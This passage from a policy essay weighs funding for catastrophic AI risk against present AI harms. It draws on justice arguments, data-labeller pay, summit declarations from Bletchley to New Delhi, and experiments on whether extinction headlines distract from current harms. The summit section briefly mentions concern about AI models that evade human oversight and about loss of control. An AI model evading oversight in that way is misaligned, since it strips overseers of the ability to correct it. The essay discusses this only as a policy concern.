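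A fund with $100 million could begin with projects that are worth their cost even if the risk of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, which may include screening orders for synthetic DNA. If these projects take $20 million, the fund could divide the remaining $80 million according to how confident its members are that catastrophe work would do more good per dollar than work on present harms. If their average confidence is 30 percent, catastrophe work gets $24 million and present harms get $56 million. If new evidence raised the estimated risk a thousandfold, the members' confidence might rise to 60 percent. That would move another $24 million to catastrophe work, whereas a strict comparison of expected values might move all $56 million.

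This method gives up some expected value. A member who is sure the risk is 10 percent will correctly object that, on their own figures, most of the money is going to the weaker cause. In return, the fund avoids staking its whole budget on a number nobody can check. Members could also exaggerate their confidence to get a larger share for their favourite cause, so they should write down their estimates, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's.

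A small foundation has less reason than a national government to split its money between the two fields. It is unlikely to be able to fund all the best projects in either, so it can choose one and learn to judge proposals well. A national government spends enough to run into diminishing returns. If it put everything into one field, it would fund mediocre projects there while good ones in the other went unfunded.

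The fund could spend $8 million of the $24 million on testing models and hold the rest until the testers report. If the testers find dangerous flaws and the laboratories fix them, members should raise their estimate of what further money would achieve. Doubling that estimate would raise the expected benefit as much as doubling the probability of catastrophe, and is much easier to support with evidence.

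## Asking who bears the harm and who sets the priorities

A programme that prevents $1 billion in fraud has the same expected value whether the victims are rich investors or pensioners who lose everything. Expected value also leaves out who caused the damage and whether the victims had any say in what governments did about it. Many people who want present harms to come first care most about these questions, and they could agree that catastrophe is fairly likely without changing their minds.

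### The argument from justice

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her earlier research showed who would lose from such a shift. For *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

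In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further, tracing the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they believe descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this pursuit harms marginalized groups and centralizes power, while the people behind it escape accountability by talking about safety and the benefit of humanity. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead because, they say, nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything. An idea with ugly origins may still be correct, so this history can't show whether a warning about catastrophe is true, but it is better evidence about who has been setting the priorities.

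Together with the rights-based case that Michele Loi, the lead author of AlgorithmWatch's position paper, makes with Müller and Spielkamp, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Present AI harms fall mostly on people who were already disadvantaged.
2. Companies and agencies that profit from the systems cause these harms, so they owe the victims repair.
3. The people harmed have had little say in what governments and funders treat as urgent.
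4. A duty to people who are being wronged now comes before a duty to prevent a larger loss that may never happen.

If all four are true, present harms should come first even when a catastrophe is a real possibility.

The first premise is true of some present harms but not all. It fits the hospital program that passed over sick Black patients well. But investment fraud takes the most from people with savings, and many of the young workers missing from AI-exposed occupations have degrees. The premise gives an adviser who accepts it a reason to put some present harms ahead of others, but not to put all of them ahead of catastrophe.

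The second premise is mainly about who should pay. If a hospital's software denied patients care, the hospital and the vendor owe those patients compensation, and a legislature can make them pay it without changing its research budget. A foundation that harmed nobody doesn't owe compensation, but a government does if its own agencies used the software.

### The people who label the data

Some of the best evidence for the second premise concerns the workers who label text and images to train models. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME (*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*) that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture, which it needed to train a filter. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour for Sama, whose workers in Nairobi took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.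 All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred.

Sama replied that its rate also covered managers, buildings and other costs. Perrigo noted that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, so the pay was close to the local minimum. The pay may seem ordinary compared with other jobs in Nairobi, but exploitative compared with the contract price or with what the workers had to read. The contracts were worth only about $200,000, so they can't show what labellers earn in general, but they do show a harm that fraud complaints and audits of hiring software will not detect.

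The work was also meant to make a product safer, which is awkward for both sides. A laboratory that wants its model to refuse questions about nerve agents may need people to read and label such questions too, so efforts to prevent catastrophe can also lead to workers being treated badly. Funders could set a minimum wage in their contracts and pay for counselling. The workers have also made their own demands. In May 2023, more than 150 content moderators and data labellers met in Nairobi and pledged to form a union.

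### Does repair come before prevention?

Suppose a leak at a chemical plant has made 100 people ill, and one of the plant's tanks has a 5 percent chance of exploding and killing 10,000. The company owes the 100 people treatment, but it couldn't justify waiting until they have all recovered before looking at the tank. The neighbours also have a claim of justice, because the company is endangering them for profit without their consent.

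This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, which treats preventing a catastrophe as a kind of charity. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is right, a few companies are imposing that risk on eight billion people, most of whom live in countries without a leading AI laboratory. A job applicant rejected by a biased program and a farmer who might die in an AI-enabled pandemic could both have complaints against the same companies.

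Loi, Müller and Spielkamp would reply that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights. That is a good reason for a government to stop using a discriminatory program at once, even if waiting would save money that it could spend on testing models. It is a weaker reason to finish compensating every past victim before testing any models, because people who may die in a catastrophe also have a right to life. Their claim is stronger the more likely they are to die. It is hard to put off if the chance is 10 percent and much easier if it is 0.01 percent, so the justice argument depends partly on the probability.

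Extinction would kill the poor along with everyone else, and lesser catastrophes would probably hurt them most. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, according to Our World in Data. An adviser who puts the disadvantaged first therefore has a reason to recommend funding disease surveillance and vaccine production in poorer countries, whether the next pandemic comes from a laboratory, an animal or someone using AI.

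Prevention may also burden some people more than others. Participants in one discussion at the Bletchley summit correctly warned that developers can't withdraw a dangerous open model after releasing it. But a start-up in Dhaka or Nairobi may have no other capable model it can afford to adapt. If governments restrict open models to protect everyone, they should at least work out what the start-up will use instead.

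### What governments and scholars in the Global South ask for

African ministers endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. Its five areas of focus are using AI for development, building capabilities, minimizing risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. Building capabilities means acquiring the computing power, data sets and skills that most African countries lack. Only one of the five areas is about risk, so a funder who asks whether African governments would rather address bias or extinction leaves out most of what those governments want.

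In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that AI built in the West suits African problems poorly, holds back local products and leaves the continent relying on foreign software and infrastructure. Language is part of the problem, since a health chatbot is little use to a patient whose language it handles badly. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds language tools for Africans.

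Other scholars from the region work on catastrophe. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu, with Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, disputes the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter in governing catastrophic AI risk. They argue that countries such as India could have considerable influence, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because Southern coalitions have shaped international rules before. People who share their view would want more Southern involvement in catastrophe policy, and would lose out if donors assumed that Africans care only about jobs and data.

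### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The official agenda of the international AI summits changed with the host. Britain held the first in November 2023 and chose to focus on misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said this was "not to minimise" wider risks to society, and pointed to existing work on those at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. This division of labour was reasonable for members of those bodies. But no African country belongs to the OECD, the Council of Europe or the G7, so it left present harms to be discussed at meetings that most African governments couldn't attend as members.

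The first day's programme reflected the same choice. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. The fourth group, which discussed society, called known risks from frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Four more roundtables discussed what developers, governments and scientists should do, and one of them made narrowing global inequality a priority. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen asked for more voices from the Global South and warned that generative AI would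 probably widen global divides.

The governments' joint texts changed a good deal over the four summits.

| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Inclusion and development | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | A paragraph supporting AI capacity in developing countries | 28 countries and the EU, including China and three African states |
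| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks from chemical and biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight | A section on sharing benefits and on joint research with developing countries | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, none from the Global South; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, including three African states but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | None named | Digital divides, capacity-building, work and market concentration | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and seven African states, without the US or UK |
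| New Delhi, February 2026 | None named | Access to computing resources, skills, science and economic growth | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK, China and 12 African states |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers catastrophic risks, but its signatories also called it urgent to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. Ministers in Seoul were more specific about the worst cases. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, includes their plan to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that supported the plan.

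By the Paris summit, the emphasis had moved to "action", meaning the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Signatories of the summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) promised a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but named no catastrophic danger. The co-hosts, France and India, persuaded China to sign but not the United States or Britain, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vice President JD Vance had told the meeting that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed Britain's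 refusal to its alignment with the United States and its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

New Delhi hosted the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening an agenda that had centred on frontier risks. It counts Paris among the earlier, risk-centred meetings, but that description hardly fits the Paris statement. Governments supported affordable access to AI resources, energy-efficient systems and retraining for workers in the final New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

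Advocates of action on present harms did badly in New Delhi, even though catastrophe had left the agenda. The host broadened the agenda from safety to development, but present victims gained nothing they could enforce. The signatories did not mention discrimination, privacy or human rights, all of which the Bletchley signatories had named or alluded to. Nor did they mention the people who label data. On security they recognized "industry-led voluntary measures", and they described most of their initiatives as voluntary or non-binding, which may help explain why the United States and Britain signed. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports separate voluntary commitments on frontier AI, including gathering evidence on jobs and skills.

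The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the Geneva theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and says preparatory consultations will be open to civil society. Swiss officials said they want to highlight international law and fundamental rights, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that President Guy Parmelin urged smaller nations to organize so that a few major powers don't control AI governance. The consultations are these nations' best chance to organize, because the Swiss hosts have left the programme open to change.

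### Putting fairness into a budget

Economists use distribution weights to count a dollar lost by a poor person more heavily than a dollar lost by a rich one. In a simple version, the weight is a typical income divided by the victim's income. Suppose a typical household earns $60,000. One programme would prevent $50 million in investment fraud against households earning $120,000, and another would stop agencies from wrongly withholding $20 million in benefits from households earning $20,000. The fraud programme gets a weight of one half and counts as $25 million, while the benefits programme gets a weight of three and counts as $60 million, so the benefits programme ranks higher once the losses are weighted.

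Weights are less help in choosing between present harms and extinction, because the committee has to apply them to both. If people with a tenth of the income would pay a tenth as much to avoid the same danger, their lives count a tenth as much in an unweighted calculation. The weight of ten makes every life count the same. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, compared with $3.4 quadrillion for Americans alone. A committee that adopts weights and counts foreigners would therefore need a smaller reduction in risk to justify catastrophe work.

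Committees can also include affected people. This works best if they join before anyone draws up the shortlist, since a data labeller who joins afterwards can only choose among other people's ideas. The fund should pay her for her time and explain in writing why it rejected any of her proposals. She will know far more than an economist about what the work does to people, but not necessarily how many others it affects. The future victims of a pandemic can't take part, so somebody has to be responsible for raising their interests too.

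A minimum share of funding is the cruder tool, but it is the easiest to enforce. A fund that plans to spend $56 million on present harms could reserve $20 million of it for projects chosen by affected communities. The reserve changes nothing if those projects would have received $20 million anyway. It also fails if most of the money goes to, for example, a London charity that writes reports about Kenya. The fund should therefore record where the money is spent and who decided how to spend it.

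### When one voice stands for many countries

All three tools can go wrong if the adviser treats the Global South as having a single interest. India ended its summit with what Nolan calls a "$200 billion boost", and it may hope to become a major producer of AI. Gambia, which endorsed the same declaration, is more likely to remain a customer. Giving a government a seat also doesn't ensure that its workers are represented, because the government may want labelling contracts for the jobs they bring, while the labellers want better pay and a union even if some contracts then go elsewhere.

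It is hard to tell what a country wants from the summit texts it signed. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed the texts at all four summits, including the ministers' statement in Seoul, so a campaigner could cite the same five governments as alarmed about catastrophe or as mainly interested in development. Nigeria signed the first three but is not on the New Delhi list, and South Africa is only on the Paris list. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that endorsing it required little of any country. An adviser would learn more from a ministry's budget, or from asking Kenyan labellers and Kenyan biosecurity researchers separately how they would spend the next million dollars.

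## Testing whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other

One subject can easily displace another at a summit with a fixed programme, like the one at Bletchley Park. This is less obviously true of newspaper readers, who can worry about both fraud and extinction. For about fifty years, researchers have studied how public issues compete for attention, mostly using subjects other than AI, and a few have now tested the AI case directly.

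### Arenas with limited room

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk published an influential theory of this competition in 1988. They treat public attention as a scarce resource that social problems compete for in "arenas" such as newspapers and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, since a front page has room for only so many stories and a committee has time for only so many hearings. Drama helps a problem enter an arena, and the problem needs new drama to stay there. Arenas also affect one another. For example, a reporter writes about a hearing, and a legislator who reads the story calls another hearing.

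It isn't clear which AI risk would attract more attention under this theory. Extinction is more dramatic than a hospital program that underestimates how sick patients are, but fraud has new victims to report every week, while people can only issue new warnings about extinction.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned the idea of limited room into an equation. It predicts how the share of people who call an issue the country's most important problem changes from one week to the next:

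> Change in concern = b × (news about the issue × people concerned about rival issues) − c × (news about rival issues × people concerned about the issue)

The first part is recruitment, in which news about an issue draws people from its rivals. The second is defection, in which news about the rivals draws people away from it. The numbers b and c measure how strongly people respond to the news.

Suppose that 20 percent of people are mainly concerned about present AI harms and 10 percent about extinction, and that one week brings 5 stories about present harms and 10 about extinction. If b and c are both 0.01, the stories about present harms raise the share mainly concerned about those harms by half a percentage point, and the extinction stories lower it by two, for a net fall of 1.5 points. But extinction stories might instead make readers more worried about AI in general. In that case c would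 be negative, and at −0.01 the same ten stories would add two points. The distraction argument, as it applies to public concern, therefore depends on the sign and size of c.

Zhu tested his model on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared the counts with polls. The deficit and the war did draw public concern away from each other. Concern shifted to the deficit around the government shutdown in October 1990, and to the war when Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as allied troops gathered.

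However, stories about the deficit and the war increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about how the deficit or the war would affect the economy. Recession stories seemed to draw some people away from the other two issues, but the effect was not statistically significant. Zhu concludes that four of the six relationships fit the zero-sum model. That is generous, because only two of those four are significant, and the remaining two relationships are significant in the opposite direction. He also had only sixteen polls and interpolated the weeks between them.

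Zhu mentions another study, in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Problems that seem related may compete less for attention, and the two kinds of AI risk at least involve the same technology.

Over a longer period, competition between issues appears to be normal. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans for the country's most important problem. They found that issues mostly competed and that this had not changed over time, although issues connected with postmaterialist values, such as self-expression, were more likely to rise together. The question may have contributed to this result, because someone who can name only one problem has to drop it to name another. But Zhu reports that people name only four or five issues on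 average even when pollsters let them name as many as they like, so the limit isn't just a product of the question.

Political scientists have found that governments' attention shifts unevenly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that specialized committees and agencies handle many issues at once, so most policies barely change for years. Then people start to see an issue differently, or a new institution takes it up, and top politicians suddenly act on it, though they can attend to only a few such issues at a time. If this applies to AI, attention to extinction risk could have no effect on work against discrimination for years and then take up most of a legislative session.

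John Kingdon, another political scientist, argues that governments act when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. He calls this a policy window, which usually closes quickly. People with a proposal ready can use a window opened by someone else's problem. A hearing about a rogue AI agent could lead to a law on deepfakes if legislators have already drafted that bill. It could also take the only hearing slot that year, leaving none for deepfakes.

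### Rivals or allies

These theories allow for two opposite results when coverage of extinction risk from AI increases. If the two AI risks compete with each other for attention, present harms get less of it and subjects outside AI are largely unaffected. If attention to one AI risk increases attention to the other, both gain attention at the expense of subjects such as climate change or crime.

The 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea suggests that even two accounts of the same event can compete for attention. Over four months of news, blogs and tweets, the government and the ferry's owner were competing targets for blame, and attention to the government's part in the disaster and attention to the owner displaced each other. Critics of extinction talk similarly complain that it shifts blame for harms that companies are causing now onto a future machine.

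Attention to one risk can also fall when no other risk is competing for it. Downs (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades into boredom, often with little connection to whether the problem has improved. If newspapers ran fewer stories about biased software after 2023, editors might have grown tired of the subject, which is another reason not to rely on a trend alone.

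### The pandemic and worry about climate change

Psychologists have tested a related idea, the finite pool of worry. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat frightens them more, others frighten them less. Research on the 2008 recession gave this some support, since the recession seemed to reduce concern about climate change in Britain and the United States (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*). The Covid-19 pandemic then provided a better test, because it arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to public opinion about the climate.

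*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 percent chose Covid-19.

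School strikes and Australian wildfires were also in the news between the two surveys, and could have raised concern about climate change enough to hide a fall. This seems unlikely, because Evensen and colleagues found no significant correlation between hearing about these events and a change in how seriously people took climate change, but they don't rule it out.

The topics people discussed changed much more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found an even steeper drop on Facebook in the United States. Before late March 2020, links about climate change typically made up 0.25 percent of the links people shared in a day. Over the next four and a half months they made up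 0.05 percent, an 80 percent fall. The number of climate links also fell, so added Covid links don't explain the drop in share. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared worry and attention directly in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid-19 and paid it more attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This suggests that people may have limited attention for risks even if their capacity for worry is not limited in the same way.

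Some findings don't fit this division. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh found that people tweeted less about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher. They took this as support for the finite pool of worry, though the number of tweets measures attention rather than worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) comes closer to measuring worry. It reports that climate tweets also expressed less fear and anxiety during Covid-19 surges, even after allowing for climate coverage, natural disasters and political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Tweets show only what people chose to post, which may explain why these results differ from those of surveys.

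Błaszczyk and Dyczek's review describes a survey experiment that Genschel and colleagues ran in several European countries. Mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. People can apparently stay worried about a problem and still become less willing to support action on it. But in a similar experiment in Germany, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

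Błaszczyk and Dyczek's survey suggests that one danger may even make people more alert to another. In autumn 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 Ukrainians and asked how much the war had affected their lives and how worried they were about extreme weather caused by climate change. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44 percent of those least affected. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the hardest-hit group. But the interviewers asked everyone only once, so anxious people may have given high answers to both questions.

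If people respond to AI risks as they did to climate change, a month of headlines about extinction would leave them about as worried about sexual deepfakes as before, but they would talk about deepfakes less. That could still be a serious loss for campaigners who need press coverage.

### Three experiments with extinction headlines

The pandemic evidence concerns two quite different threats. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to the other. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

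The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Each person took part in only one. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about extinction and similar catastrophes, about present harms, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

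Participants then rated statements about AI. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They realized that this question mixed probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

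The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3, both on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

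| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so some differences would look significant by chance, and the adjusted figure allows for this.

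Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first change is significant after adjustment. The results therefore don't establish that extinction headlines make people more concerned about present harms, though they fit the two concerns reinforcing each other better than competing. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

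The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 is the exception, and a critic of extinction talk would expect it. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might find a biased hiring program less important by comparison. The adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and such a small difference doesn't justify ignoring the result.

Study 3 is a better reason for doubt because it was larger, asked each participant to rate all the statements instead of one chosen at random, and found a small increase. Calculated from its P value, the plausible range for the true effect runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, at least for the people and questions in Study 3. But half the participants in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 had no British participants. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can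 check whether the British participants produced the fall in Study 2.

The experiments also made it easy for both concerns to rise, because participants could give every danger a high rating. Someone with only one petition to sign or $20 to donate has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about a petition and had people rank AI's effects in the earlier studies, but they base their main conclusion on the ratings.

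The control group is a further limitation. A comparison with people who read nothing estimates the effect of adding an extinction story when space is unlimited, whereas an editor who prints one usually leaves out another story, which might have been about fraud. To estimate the effect of that choice, researchers should compare readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about present harms.

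Participants also read only five headlines, once each. By September 2026 a regular newspaper reader could have seen hundreds of warnings over three years, some from people who build the systems. The effect could grow with repetition, or it could fade as readers get used to the warnings. The participants were members of the public, so their answers can't show what editors, legislators or grant officers would do.

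In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. This cautious wording is easier to defend than the unqualified claim in the article's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts her findings with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because a government can overlook a harm that the public still worries about.

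Arvind Narayanan, who objects to using extinction estimates in policy, welcomed the experiments and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason. He also thinks the rival coalitions have often benefited from each other's policy work, but a survey of readers can't test that claim because it concerns laws and orders.

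More recent research has looked at longer exposure, but not always at both risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asking how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority the risk deserved. Even a large shift in those answers couldn't show whether the talk distracted people from present harms. The organizers of the next such event could learn more by adding a few questions about fraud and discrimination.

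### Searches and followers in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who works closer to the catastrophe side looked at whether people had stopped searching Google for present harms, and for the advocates who work on them, in the months after the extinction statement.

The researcher used search data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. In this model, general interest in AI raises searches about both extinction and present harms, and extinction searches may also directly affect present-harm searches. After controlling for general interest in AI, the researcher treated any remaining connection between the two kinds of search as the effect of extinction talk.

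In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in extinction searches increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 standard deviations and reduced searches for copyright by the same amount. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take searches from an average level to about the 62nd percentile. Searches for Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", rose by 0.4 standard deviations.

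The researcher examined 14 topics, people and organizations on the present-harms side, and for ten of them the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were the three above and "AI ethics", which had a coefficient of −0.1. Of these four clear effects, the two positive ones were for a critic and a campaign group, and the two negative ones were for topics. Extinction stories may have led readers to look up the critics whom journalists quoted without making them curious about the topics those critics discuss. Four results are too few to establish this, and "copyright" covers much that is unrelated to AI.

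A negative coefficient is also consistent with a rise in searches. Searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after extinction talk took off than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that point. The model implies that they would have risen even more without the extinction talk.

The researcher admits that the model is probably wrong, because it assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and bias, for example, would increase both, and this could wrongly appear in the model as extinction talk increasing searches about present harms. One of the researcher's own checks shows the problem. The estimated effect of extinction talk on searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is famous for warning about extinction, was only 0.1, smaller than the effect on searches for Bender.

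The researcher also counted followers on Twitter, now X. Advocates focused on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all had sudden jumps around that time or soon after. This growth is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction silenced its critics. But some of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction and have no interest in stories about benefit fraud algorithms or hiring software.

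### What newspapers printed

Counts of news stories come closer to the arenas that Hilgartner and Bosk describe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts coverage from six regions by the type of risk it mentions. In Europe, 52.2 percent of the articles dealt with risks to society, 34.3 percent with legal risks or rights, and 9.0 percent with existential risk. Europe tied with the Middle East for the highest share on existential risk, so the topic evidently did not dominate the news in that sample.

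Media trends after the release of ChatGPT also fit the idea that the two risks draw attention to each other better than the idea that they compete for it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased the most, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones, so readers could have taken the phrase to mean either kind.

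ChatGPT gave newspapers new reasons to cover both subjects, so the growth in both doesn't show that coverage of one helped the other. These counts also predate the warnings of September 2026. Extinction coverage may displace little other news while there isn't much of it, but it could displace a lot once it fills front pages for weeks.

### A study that could settle it

The best experiments found no consistent drop in public concern about present harms after people read extinction headlines, so for now an adviser can reasonably stop claiming that such headlines cause one. The adviser can't yet draw the same conclusion about newspapers, legislatures or funders. A better study would need separate parts for the public and institutions.

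To test this on the public, researchers could send volunteers a daily news digest for three months. One group would get ordinary news, including some stories about present AI harms. A second would get the same digest with extinction stories in place of some sports coverage. A third would get it with extinction stories in place of the stories about present harms. Comparing the first two groups would show whether extinction stories themselves reduce concern about present harms. Comparing the second and third would show how losing the stories about present harms affects that concern.

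Participants would rate each danger and divide $100 of real money among charities working on present AI harms, catastrophe, and other subjects such as climate change. Dividing the money would force them to choose between causes and show whether AI as a whole was taking support from the others. The researchers should ask again three months after the digests stop. If they measured concern as Hoes and Gilardi did, they would need roughly 20,000 people, about four times as many as in Study 3, to reliably detect a fall of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Also surveying everyone before the digests start would reduce that number.

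Few editors would let researchers decide how much coverage to give a story, but unrelated events sometimes have nearly the same effect. When Jacob Coxon's warning became news in September 2026, some local papers probably gave it little room because they had a flood or a strike to cover. Researchers could compare how many stories about fraud, bias and deepfakes those papers printed afterward with the number in similar papers that covered the warning heavily. They would need to check that both groups had been printing similar numbers of these stories beforehand. They should also leave out the weeks of the flood or strike, since those events would have pushed out these stories too.

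Suppose the newspapers that covered the warning heavily printed 100 more extinction stories than the others over the following six months. If they also printed 30 fewer stories about present harms, attention to extinction would have reduced attention to present harms in those newspapers. If they printed 30 more, and fewer about subjects outside AI, attention to extinction would have increased attention to present harms. The researchers could then check whether legislators who relied on the two groups of newspapers asked different questions in hearings.

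Funders are harder to study this way because a handful of foundations make most of the decisions, and no random event divides them into groups that researchers can compare. Researchers would have to ask program officers what each grant had competed against, preferably soon after the decision. Critics and defenders of extinction talk should also agree on the measures, and on how large a fall in attention to present harms would count as distraction, before anyone collects the data.

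## Checking bills, hearings and executive orders for crowding out

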